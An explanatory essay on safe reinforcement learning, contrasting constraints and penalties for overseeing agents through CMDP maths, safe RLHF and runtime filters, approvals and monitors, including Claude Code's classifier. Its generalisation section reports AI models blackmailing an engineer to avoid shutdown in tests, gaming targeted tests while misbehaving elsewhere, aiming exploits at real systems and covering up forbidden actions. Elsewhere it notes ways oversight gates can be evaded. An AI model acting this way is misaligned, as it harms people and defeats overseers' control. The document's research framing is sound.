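# Constraints and objectives as two ways to understand the oversight of learning agents

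## Agents, their objectives and three kinds of oversight

A learning agent is a program that acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Researchers have trained such agents to play games and steer robots. Many of today's agents are language models that use tools to run commands, edit files and send messages on someone's behalf. Some of those actions cause irreversible harm, so developers add oversight, meaning software or people that check what the agent is about to do or has already done.

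Some people describe this oversight as a constraint, a requirement that the agent must meet however much reward it would gain by breaking it. Others treat it as part of the objective, the quantity that training maximises, so that a violation becomes a penalty to weigh against everything else. The two descriptions allow different promises about how the agent will behave. People also use "constraint" loosely, to mean a cap on the average number of violations, a ban on single actions or a ranking of goals.

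### The agent and its objective

The usual mathematical model of such an agent is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, define it by five parts:

- a set of states, the situations in which the agent may find itself;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for a given state and action;
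- a reward function, which gives the number the agent receives for taking an action in a state;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which shrinks rewards the later they come.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses: for each state, a probability for each action. Learning changes the policy. The objective is the expected return,

J(π) = E_π [ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + … ]

where π is the policy and R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts for 8.1. The E stands for an average over all the ways things might turn out, and that average matters a good deal for safety. A policy that does very well on most days and something awful on a few can have a higher expected return than a policy that never does anything awful. It depends on how large a negative number the designer attached to the awful thing,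 if any.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, therefore requires the state to include everything about the past that affects the future. For example, a policy that reads only the state cannot follow a rule such as "no more than three payments a week to a new supplier" unless the state includes a running count of these payments.

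The same chapter states the assumption behind the formula, the "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number. If that is right without exception, a safety requirement must fit into the reward somehow. But the chapter also warns designers to use reward to specify what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. Oversight rules are very often about how an agent acts ("ask before you delete"), which is perhaps one reason they fit awkwardly into a reward function.

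A tool-using language model fits this picture, except that it receives an observation, such as the output of a command, instead of the full state of the world. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) models it as a partially observable MDP. The agent can write text, which leaves the outside world unchanged, or call a tool, which fetches information or changes something. It receives a reward for completing the task, and sometimes smaller rewards for progress along the way. In the same terms, the older practice of training chatbots on human preferences is a one-step process in which the model receives a prompt and gives a response, so an overseer only had to read the response. With a tool-using agent, step 40 depends on what the first 39 steps did to the files, and the overseer, like the agent, often sees only part of the state.

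A payments assistant provides an example small enough to calculate by hand, using invented numbers. When an invoice arrives, the assistant can either pay it at once or verify it first. Paying at once earns a reward of 10 but has a 20% chance of breaking a rule, such as one against paying unapproved suppliers. Verifying first earns only 6 because it takes time, but it carries no risk of breaking the rule. The assistant cannot tell beforehand which invoices are the bad ones. A payment that breaks the rule still earns 10 unless some layer of oversight blocks it, in which case it earns 0. The rewards include no penalty for the violation itself, so anyone who wants the rule kept has to add something.

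### One action, three layers

What oversight can add depends on the difference between the proposed action, which is what the agent tries to do, and the executed action, which is what takes effect after oversight. In older game-playing systems the two were mostly the same. Present-day agent software separates them by design. In *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for tool-using agents, the language model only proposes actions, and the host application authorises their execution.

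Three kinds of layer work in or after that gap. A filter automatically allows, blocks or replaces a proposed action before it takes effect. An approval is a step at which a person, or another system, must consent. A monitor observes and scores behaviour but does not stop anything by itself. The field uses these terms less consistently. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) separates systems that observe and report from systems that observe and intervene, because the papers it surveys call both "runtime monitoring". *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) groups checks before, during and after execution together as runtime guardrails.

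Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has all three layers. Until recently, it asked its user before running commands. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most of these questions with an automatic classifier by default for individual and team subscribers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the system works and lists cases adapted from the company's incident log. In one case, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent lists the branches on the shared server, builds a pattern that matches the old ones, and proposes a command to delete them.

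The filter first applies fixed rules, which allow read-only tools and also edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review and reverse those edits. A command that deletes things on a server matches neither rule, so it goes to the classifier, which is itself a language model. The classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no verdict, tuned to block too much. Only if that verdict flags the command does the classifier give a slower one with written reasoning. Its input consists of the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to allow an action. Here the request was vague and the deletion irreversible, so the classifier should block the command. The agent then receives a refusal, the reason for it, and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block.

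Suppose the agent keeps proposing variants and the classifier keeps blocking them. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and puts the decision to the user. This is the approval. If the user consents, the command runs and the branches are gone. (Where no user is present to ask, the process simply ends.)

The monitor comes later. Anthropic's safety pipeline, for example, flags some sessions for review. In a study of sessions from May and June 2026, drawn from accounts that had opted in, Anthropic used a model to give each flagged session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Somebody may tighten the filter because of such scores, but that does not restore the branches.

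The same software can serve as a filter in one place and a monitor in another. When Claude Code hands part of a task to a second agent, the handover waits for the classifier's decision, so the classifier can refuse it. When the second agent returns its results, they don't wait for a decision, and the classifier can only attach a warning to them. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that human approval is not itself a governance mechanism, only an action that such a mechanism can trigger. In the branch example, a counter of blocked commands triggered the approval, and a different trigger would have brought the user in at a different moment or not at all.

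Designers have not settled what should trigger human oversight. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common arrangements: consent before every consequential action, review of results afterwards, and escalation to a person when a risk signal appears. Claude Code has moved from consent towards escalation. The general reason, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), is that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends placing human decisions where risk, irreversibility and sensitivity require them. Approval was still the norm in April 2026, when *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found it in 15 of the 21 production agent systems examined. The paper also reported that no deployed system relied on a language model alone to judge whether an action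 was safe. That claim is harder to maintain with auto mode as a default, since a user may now go through a whole session without being asked a question, though the person is still there as a fallback.

### Constraint, objective or environment

All of this describes machinery. It leaves open what the machinery amounts to in the mathematics of the agent, and there are three candidates.

On the constraint view, a layer defines what is admissible, and the agent does the best it can within those bounds. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write this as maximising expected reward over the feasible policies, those that satisfy the safety requirement. Langlois and Everitt give a version for single actions. Each state has a set of permitted actions, every other action gets probability zero, and the remaining probabilities are scaled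 up to sum to one. For the payments assistant, a designer might forbid payment without verification, or cap the share of payments that break the rule. Neither constraint changes the rewards of 10 and 6. Raising the 10 to 1,000 would increase the agent's incentive to break the rule without changing what is admissible.

On the objective view, a layer changes the agent's reward. The designer subtracts a penalty whenever a payment breaks the rule, and training maximises what is left. Every policy remains available, but those that break the rule score lower. In *Position*, a paper that favours constraints for non-negotiable requirements, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out that a constraint requires the designer to specify an acceptable level of violations, such as "at most one in a hundred". With a penalty, the designer instead specifies how violations trade off against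 performance, and the level that results is a by-product. In their example, a language model required to produce no unsafe responses still produces a few, because doing so makes it slightly more helpful. They also acknowledge that penalties give ordinary training methods a single number to optimise and suit requirements that are matters of degree, and that constrained problems can be hard to solve.

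The remaining possibility is that the layer is part of the agent's environment. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. By this rule, a robot's motors are outside the agent, and so would be a filter on a company's payment server. For the payments assistant, the filter affects what happens after it chooses "pay at once". Sometimes the money goes out, and sometimes it does not and the reward is 0. Nobody has set a penalty, but when a payment is blocked, the assistant misses the reward of 10 it would have received.

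Langlois and Everitt formalize this environment view by adding to the MDP the probability that each action is executed, given the policy and the state. The model can include a supervisor who inspects the inside of a neural network before letting it proceed. It also makes clear that an agent may adapt to its overseers as it would to any other part of its environment.

One filter can fall under more than one of these descriptions, sometimes depending on how the learner records rewards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) studies shields, which are filters computed from a formal specification and a model of the environment. When a shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the learner has to record some reward for the action it proposed. The shield becomes part of the objective if the learner records a punishment, but remains part of the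 environment if it records the reward that the safe action earned.

### Four questions to ask of a guarantee

An agent may come with an assurance, from a vendor or a theorem, that it "satisfies its safety constraint". The value of that assurance depends on four things.

Constraints differ in what they bound. Wachi and colleagues compare seven formulations, which range from a limit on the expected total of some cost to a limit that must hold at every step with probability one. For example, suppose two assistants each handle 100 invoices a month for 100 months. Assistant A breaks the rule exactly once every month. Assistant B has 99 clean months and one unpredictable month in which all 100 payments break it. Both average one violation a month, so a limit of one expected violation a month allows both. A limit of 1% on the chance of any violation in a given month allows B but not A, and a ban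 on all violations excludes both.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a limit on average cumulative cost that implies a limit on the probability of any violation (exactly so when there is no discounting), but an agent can meet the second limit without meeting the first. In the invoice case, a cap of 0.01 expected violations a month would keep the monthly chance of any violation at or below 1%, but it would also exclude assistant B, which already met the 1% limit.

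Limits on single actions miss violations that arise only from a combination of actions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* warns that someone could manipulate an agent into reaching an approval gate through steps that are each innocuous but together break a rule. Dantas and colleagues found that runtime enforcement for language-model agents provides guarantees only over single steps or short horizons.

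Some guarantees hold for any policy behind the oversight layer. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues, for example, are meant to work at any stage of learning and largely regardless of the learning algorithm. Solving a constrained training problem gives a guarantee only for the policy that solves it, so a neural network that training has brought close to that solution may still exceed the limit.

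It matters whether oversight applies during training, after it, or both. In medical treatment or planetary exploration, a mistake made during learning can be disastrous, and Wachi and colleagues describe formulations that require safety from the first trial. Another problem arises when oversight ends with training. Langlois and Everitt mention a supervisor who overrides an autonomous car during training to keep it on the road but will not be there afterwards. A policy that relies on those corrections will perform worse without them than its training record suggests. Even when training involves no supervisor, Ramirez and colleagues note, a constraint that holds on the training data may not hold on new data.

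Each kind of oversight depends on assumptions. A shield needs a model that allows for everything the real environment can do, and its guarantee no longer holds if the environment does something else. Anthropic withholds the output of the agent's tools from Claude Code's classifier to keep hostile text away from it, and accepts that the classifier therefore cannot tell, for example, whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. An approval protects against a bad command only if the person reads the command. Nearly every filter also assumes that the agent's actions pass through it, which may not hold for an agent that can write and run its own code.

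Suppose a company says that its payments assistant never pays an unapproved supplier, because a filter checks each payee against a list. This claim applies to each payment rather than to an average, and it holds for any policy the assistant follows, as long as the filter is running. It is true only if the list is right and every payment goes through the filter. Because the filter checks only the payee, it doesn't stop the assistant from paying an approved supplier twice for the same invoice.

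## Constraints on expected behaviour in Markov decision processes

A payee filter restricts individual payments, but much of the research on safe reinforcement learning uses a looser requirement that limits the average amount of something unwanted. The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and the usual reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

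A CMDP is an MDP with a cost function and a limit. The cost function gives a number c for the harm that an action does in a state. Expected cost then has the same form as expected return:

J_C(π) = E_π [ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

The problem is to maximise J(π) over the policies for which J_C(π) ≤ d. If each violation has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0 and there is no discounting, J_C(π) is the expected number of violations and d is the upper limit on that number. A designer with several concerns can add a cost function for each, with its own limit.

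*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) describes these limits as restricting the set of allowable policies. They exclude policies whose costs are too high on average, without removing any action from any state, so an allowed policy may still occasionally choose the worst available action.

### Spending a violation budget

The payments assistant earns 10 for paying at once, with a 20% chance of breaking the rule, and 6 for verifying first. Suppose its owner sets a budget of 0.05 violations per invoice. If the assistant pays at once with probability p, then

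expected reward = 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p

expected violations = 0.2p

The budget requires 0.2p ≤ 0.05, so p can be at most 0.25. Reward rises with p, so the best policy pays immediately with probability 0.25 and earns an expected reward of 7.0 per invoice.

Always paying at once would earn 10 but cause violations at four times the permitted rate. Always verifying would earn 6 and use none of the violation budget. The optimal policy lies between the two and requires the assistant to choose at random. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, note that an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy without randomness, whereas the optimal policy of a CMDP may need it.

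Over 1,000 invoices, this policy pays about 250 without checking, and about 50 of those payments break the rule. The assistant could avoid breaking the rule by verifying every invoice, but each unverified payment earns 4 more, so the optimal policy deliberately breaks the rule as often as the budget permits. The violations are therefore not a sign that training went wrong. If the owner chose 0.05 as the worst tolerable rate, the actual rate will be 0.05.

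An auditor would probably not accept a coin toss as the reason for an unverified payment. A counter could replace the coin if the state includes the count. Paying every fourth invoice without verifying it gives the same average, but also the same 50 violations.

### Occupancy measures and the linear programme

With one state and two actions, the answer takes a few lines. In most tasks an action also affects which states come later, so expected return is a complicated, non-linear function of the policy. The standard way round this is to describe a policy by how often it does each thing. Bai and colleagues define the occupancy measure of a policy as

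λ(s,a) = (1 − γ) [ P(s₀=s, a₀=a) + γP(s₁=s, a₁=a) + γ²P(s₂=s, a₂=a) + … ]

This is the share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a, with later steps counting for less. The factor 1 − γ makes all the shares add up to 1. Expected return is now a weighted sum of the rewards, and expected cost a weighted sum of the costs, so the whole problem becomes a linear programme, a type of optimisation that standard software solves efficiently:

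maximise Σ λ(s,a) r(s,a)

subject to

- Σ λ(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ (1 − γ)d
- Σₐ λ(s′,a) = (1 − γ)ρ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) λ(s,a), for every state s′
- λ(s,a) ≥ 0

Here ρ gives the probability of starting in each state. The second condition requires the time spent in a state to match how often the agent starts there plus how often it arrives there. Without this condition, the programme could return a mixture of situations that no policy can produce. Once the programme has found the best λ, the policy's probability of taking action a in state s is λ(s,a) divided by the total of λ over all actions in that state. For the payments assistant, this gives probabilities of 0.25 for paying at once and 0.75 for verifying.

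The linear programme also shows why the agent may need to toss a coin. The possible values of λ form a shape with flat sides, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Without a budget, at least one corner is optimal. A budget cuts off part of the shape, and the best remaining point may lie on the cut, between two of the original corners. Little randomness is needed, however. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that if some policy meets all M constraints, there is an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. With one budget, the agent therefore needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions.

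A less comfortable consequence of ρ is that the best way to act in one situation can depend on how often the others come up, because they all share one budget. Suppose the assistant can now tell familiar suppliers, where paying at once has a 2% chance of breaking the rule, from unfamiliar ones, where the chance is still 20%. The rewards and overall budget are unchanged. If all invoices come from unfamiliar suppliers, the assistant pays 25% of them at once, as before. If half do, the best policy pays every familiar supplier at once, which uses 0.01 of the 0.05 budget. The remaining 0.04 is enough to pay 40% of the unfamiliar ones at once. If only one invoice in five comes from an unfamiliar supplier, that share rises to 85%.

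The assistant treats the unfamiliar suppliers more carelessly because the rest of the pile is safer, although nothing about those suppliers has changed. In the last case, 17% of the payments to them break the rule while the overall average is still 0.05. This does not happen in an ordinary MDP, because a single policy is best from every starting state. An owner who dislikes the result can set a separate limit for each kind of supplier, but has to think of doing so beforehand.

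### Other things a constraint can bound

An expected total is one of several quantities that a constraint can limit. In the table, C is the total number of violations in a month of 100 invoices, and c_t is 1 if invoice t leads to a violation and 0 otherwise. The last column applies each form of constraint to the assistant that pays a random quarter of its invoices at once.

| What the constraint bounds | Formula | What it promises | The assistant's result |
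|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | E[C] ≤ d | A limit on the average over many months | 5 violations |
| Probability of any violation | P(C > 0) ≤ δ | A limit on the share of months with a violation | 99.4% |
| Tail risk | CVaR₀.₉₅(C) ≤ d | A limit on the average of the worst 5% of months | About 9.9 violations |
| Total, almost surely | P(C ≤ d) = 1 | No month above d | Fails for any d below 100 |
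| Expected cost of each step | E[c_t] ≤ d_t for every t | A limit on the average risk at each step | 0.05 at every step |
| Cost of each step, almost surely | P(c_t ≤ d_t) = 1 for every t | No step above its limit | Fails for any limit below 1 |

"Almost surely" is the mathematicians' phrase for "with probability one". CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is a measure from finance. Its general formula is

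CVaR_α(C) = min over η of { η + E[max(C − η, 0)] / (1 − α) }

and with α = 0.95 it averages the worst 5% of outcomes. It is useful when a few terrible months matter more than many mediocre ones, although it still averages over those terrible months.

A cap on expected violations also limits the chance of any violation because, as Wachi and colleagues show in their proof, the chance of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If the owner wants at most a 5% chance of any violation in a month, capping the expected number at 0.05 a month achieves this and lets the assistant pay one invoice in 400 immediately. An exact calculation would allow about one in 390, so the cap is only slightly stricter than necessary here. Under either limit, the reward falls from 7.0 to about 6.01 per invoice, which removes nearly all of what the assistant gained by skipping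 verification. The cap is much stricter than necessary when violations come in clusters, as assistant B's did.

If a constraint limits the probability of any violation in a month, and the policy can take the past into account, the best policy would verify nothing for the rest of the month after the first violation, because further violations that month make no difference to the constraint.

Wachi and colleagues also show how to turn a limit on a total into a limit on each step, by keeping track of the budget that remains:

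η₀ = d, and then η_{t+1} = (η_t − c_t) / γ

The total cost stays within d exactly when no step's cost exceeds what remains of d. This limit depends on the costs so far, so the designer cannot set it for each step in advance, and the software has to keep a running total.

For the payments assistant, the owner might require a guarantee of at most two violations a month. If the assistant learns immediately whether a payment broke the rule, it can pay without verification until the second violation and then verify everything. On average, that allows ten unverified payments a month and a reward of 6.4 per invoice. A budget of two violations a month on average also gives 6.4, so the guarantee does not reduce the reward. If violations come to light only in an audit at the end of the month, however, the assistant must treat every unverified payment as a possible violation. It can then make only two,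 so the late feedback lowers the reward to 6.08.

In general, Wachi and colleagues expect constraints that hold almost surely to give more safety and less reward than constraints on averages. They also mention a requirement that an agent always be able to return to its safe starting state, which fits none of the rows above. For an agent that deletes files, this requirement may be closer to what people want than any limit on the number of violations.

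### From the exact solution to a trained policy

All of this describes the exact solution, which requires knowing the transition probabilities. Nobody knows them for a realistic environment, so the agent has to learn from samples, and a learned policy may exceed its limit for several reasons.

One is estimation error. Suppose the owner got the 20% figure by checking 200 past invoices and finding 40 bad ones. The true rate could easily be 25%, and an assistant that pays a quarter of its invoices at once would then cause 0.0625 violations per invoice instead of 0.05. The usual remedy is to aim below the limit. An assistant that aims for 0.04 pays a fifth of its invoices at once, earns 6.8 instead of 7.0, and stays within 0.05 even if the true rate is 25%.

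Bai and colleagues make this remedy precise. Earlier methods typically guaranteed a policy whose reward was within an error ε of the best, but whose cost could exceed the limit by a similar amount. The new algorithm removes the excess cost by tightening the constraint slightly during learning. The number of samples it needs grows roughly as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁵ for the best previous method without excess cost. Halving the error therefore takes about 4 times as many samples instead of 32. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and assumes a simulator that can produce the next state for any chosen state and action.

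In the paper's title, "zero constraint violation" means that the expected cost does not exceed the limit. The payments assistant has zero constraint violation in this sense, even though it makes 50 bad payments per 1,000 invoices.

The guarantees are weaker for neural networks. Each update changes the policy's behaviour, so the learner needs new samples to estimate the new policy's cost. Zhang, Vuong and Ross bound how far the cost can exceed the limit after one idealised update from a policy within the limit. The bound grows with the size of the update and with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for γ = 0.99, so it can be very loose. Their method then has to approximate the ideal policy with a network, which adds further error.

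Zhang, Vuong and Ross also point out that two of the earlier methods guarantee that the policy meets its limit eventually, but not during training. Many methods raise a penalty when the cost is too high, so the agent has to break the limit before the penalty rises. Breaking the limit is acceptable in a simulator, but much less so with real payments. In the comparison of algorithms by Wachi and colleagues, several of the most widely used, including PPO-Lagrangian, have no theoretical safety guarantee during or after training. One way to avoid the risk in training is to learn only from records of past decisions, if there are enough of them.

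Finally, a policy that meets its violation budget can exceed it when conditions change. The assistant that pays 85% of unfamiliar suppliers at once was optimal when they sent one invoice in five. If they start sending half of all invoices, the same policy causes 0.095 violations per invoice, nearly twice the budget, even though no supplier has become less reliable. The guarantee in a CMDP holds only for the circumstances over which the expectation is taken.

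### Language models trained under a cost limit

Researchers have applied constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) to language models since at least 2023. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats the text so far as the state, the next token (a word or part of one) as the action, and avoiding harmful behaviour as a constraint.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training on human preferences, often uses a single score for everything people like about an answer, so helpfulness and harmlessness are traded off within that score. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Josef Dai and colleagues separated the two. People compared pairs of answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harm. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harm judgements. They then trained the language model to maximise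 average reward while keeping average cost at or below zero and staying close to its original behaviour. They used PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the weight on cost during training.

*BeaverTails* (2023) reports an early run of the method on Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Costs fell on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and rewards rose. Learned models measured both, so the result depends on how well those models reflect human judgement.

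The constraint has a weakness that the payments example lacks. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) counts an answer as safe when its cost is zero or less, so costs can be negative, and very safe answers can offset harmful ones in the average. Nine answers that score −1 and one that scores +9 average zero, which meets the limit even though the tenth answer is harmful.

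Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with a different problem, which is that *Safe RLHF* gives no formal assurance that the trained model meets its limit at all. Their method, HC-RLHF, splits the prompts into two sets. It trains on the first set under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, the average cost plus a margin for uncertainty. It then tests the trained model on the second set by calculating

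upper bound = average cost + t × (standard deviation / √m)

where m is the number of test answers and t comes from a standard statistical table for the chosen confidence level. With the limit at zero, the method returns the model only if this bound is zero or less. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer may go back to the earlier model.

Suppose 1,000 test answers have an average cost of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 2. At 95% confidence, the bound is about +0.004, and the method rejects the model. If 2,000 answers gave the same average and spread, the bound would be about −0.026, and the model would pass. The two cases differ only in the amount of evidence, not in the model's behaviour. I would argue that the ability to reject a model is valuable in a training method, since most methods return one whatever happens.

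Chittepu and colleagues prove that the method returns a model over the limit with at most a probability the user chooses, such as 5%. The version above assumes that average costs follow a normal distribution, which is a reasonable approximation for large samples. They tested the method on three models with between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by the standards of 2026. They report that it produced safe models with high probability and could improve both harmlessness and helpfulness over earlier methods.

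The 95% refers to confidence in an average score from a learned cost model, over prompts like those in the test set. It is not the share of answers that are safe. HC-RLHF trains the cost model purely on comparisons, which determine the differences between scores but not where zero lies, so adding 5 to every score would fit the human judgements equally well. *Safe RLHF* had extra training terms that pushed scores up for harmful answers and down for harmless ones, which helps to fix the zero point. HC-RLHF drops those terms, so the meaning of its limit depends on how carefully the user chooses the threshold.

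Later methods change other parts of the design. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost of a batch exceeds the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades reward off against cost while the model generates its answer. The same paper describes RAD, a 2026 method that constrains the distribution of costs instead of their mean. Of the three, RAD most directly addresses the problem of nine good answers offsetting a bad one in the average.

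### Limits in situations that training did not cover

A test on held-out prompts covers only new prompts of the same kind. Agents also encounter new kinds of situations, where the evidence about their behaviour comes from experiments rather than theorems. Most of these experiments study models that learned restrictions from examples or documents, without an explicit cost limit, but the difficulty of generalising to new kinds of situations is the same.

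Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models, in fictional tests, sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tools. That training had been enough when people mostly chatted with the models, but not once the models acted through tools.

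The obvious remedy was to train on situations like the test, so the team generated thousands of scenarios in which a model could reach its goal by unethical means, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it declined to do so. Training on these reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the answers also discussed the ethical reasons for declining, and to about 1% when the team used almost three times as much of this data.

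This direct training produced good results on the test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model trained on such scenarios, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

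Training worked better when the data was less similar to the test. In one dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. With 3 million tokens of this data, the model did as well on the test as with 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, and it did better in the audits. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. That rate is still high, and the researchers warn that even a score of zero would not rule out harmful behaviour in untested scenarios.

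Two other studies from 2026 help explain why results vary so much. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same alignment training after first training them on different documents, and the models could end up with different values. The same examples of good behaviour evidently fit more than one rule, and earlier training affects which rule the model learns. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Existing benchmarks could already measure all ten failures, which makes this the easier case.

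The most recent assessment, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), is less encouraging. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of its models, Lindsey judges that alignment training often carries over badly to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement is based on experience rather than measurement, but it comes from the same company as *Teaching Claude Why*, seven months later. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up forbidden actions.

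## When a penalty gives the same behaviour as a constraint

A CMDP keeps the limit on violations separate from the reward, but many algorithms for solving CMDPs, including the PPO-Lagrangian method behind *Safe RLHF*, turn the limit into a penalty and adjust its size during training. The right penalty often leads to the same policy as an outright ban on violations, and the choice between constraint and objective is then mostly a matter of convenience. When the limit is a budget above zero, the penalty usually doesn't lead to the same policy, even though the two problems have the same best value.

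### The Lagrangian

The Lagrangian of a CMDP with one cost is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ [ J_C(π) − d ]

where J(π) is the expected return, J_C(π) the expected cost and d the limit. The multiplier λ is a price, zero or higher, for each unit of expected cost above the limit. The term λd is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises L is simply the one that maximises expected reward minus λ per violation. That is an ordinary MDP with a penalty, and any standard training method can work on it.

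Let D(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches for a given λ. For a policy that meets the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so L is at least as large as J. D(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the best reward within the limit. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound. It is much easier than the original problem because D is convex and has one variable per limit, however complicated the policy is.

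The payments assistant pays at once with probability p, which gives an expected reward of 6 + 4p and 0.2p expected violations per invoice. With a budget of 0.05,

L(p, λ) = 6 + 4p − λ(0.2p − 0.05) = 6 + 0.05λ + p(4 − 0.2λ)

Skipping verification gains 4 and costs 0.2λ in expected penalties, and the two balance at λ = 20.

| Multiplier λ | Policy that maximises L | Violations per 1,000 invoices | D(λ) |
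|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always pay at once | 200 | 10 |
| 10 | Always pay at once | 200 | 8.5 |
| 20 | Every policy | 0 to 200 | 7 |
| 30 | Always verify | 0 | 7.5 |
| 40 | Always verify | 0 | 8 |

The lowest bound is 7.0, which equals the reward that the best policy within the budget earns by paying a quarter of the invoices at once. The duality gap, which is the difference between the lowest bound and the best constrained reward, is therefore zero. The multiplier also shows how much reward a looser budget would add. Allowing 0.01 more violations per invoice would add 20 × 0.01 = 0.2.

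### Why the gap is zero

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove that a CMDP has no duality gap whenever rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly inside every limit (Slater's condition). The result is not obvious, because expected return is not a concave function of the policy, and problems of that kind usually have a gap.

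The proof relies on occupancy measures, the shares of time that a policy spends on each action in each state. The average of two policies' occupancy measures is always the occupancy measure of a third policy, whose reward and cost are exactly halfway between theirs. Averaging their action probabilities state by state doesn't guarantee this, because the resulting policy can reach states that neither of the two visits. Since occupancy measures can be averaged this way, the curve of best reward against the cost limit is concave, meaning that it never dips below the straight line between two of its points. At each limit that Slater's condition covers, there is a straight line that touches the curve and never falls below it, and the slope of that line is the multiplier.

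Neural networks cannot represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, the resulting occupancy measure is off by at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 in the probabilities can grow to 0.1, but a good enough network makes the occupancy error as small as one likes. The result does not show that training will find the right weights.

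### The tie at the optimal penalty

A zero gap means that the best values agree, but the owner of the payments assistant needs a policy, and no penalty singles out the right one. At a penalty of 19.9 the assistant always pays at once, and at 20.1 it always verifies. At exactly 20, paying at once earns 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6 on average, the same as verifying, so every mixture of the two ties. These mixtures include the right policy, but also always paying at once, which goes far over the budget. The multiplier would also be 20 for a budget of 0.10 or 0.15, so nobody could work out the owner's budget from it.

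The problem remains when the work is more varied. Suppose again that half the invoices come from familiar suppliers, with a 2% risk, and half from unfamiliar ones, with a 20% risk. Paying a familiar supplier at once is worthwhile up to a penalty of 4/0.02 = 200. A penalty below 20 leads to 0.11 violations per invoice, one between 20 and 200 leads to 0.01, and one above 200 leads to none. No fixed penalty reliably produces 0.05. If the owner's budget is exactly 0.01, any penalty between 20 and 200 gives the best policy for it. In general, fixed penalties select policies at the corners of the trade-off curve, and a budget chosen for other reasons will usually fall between two corners.

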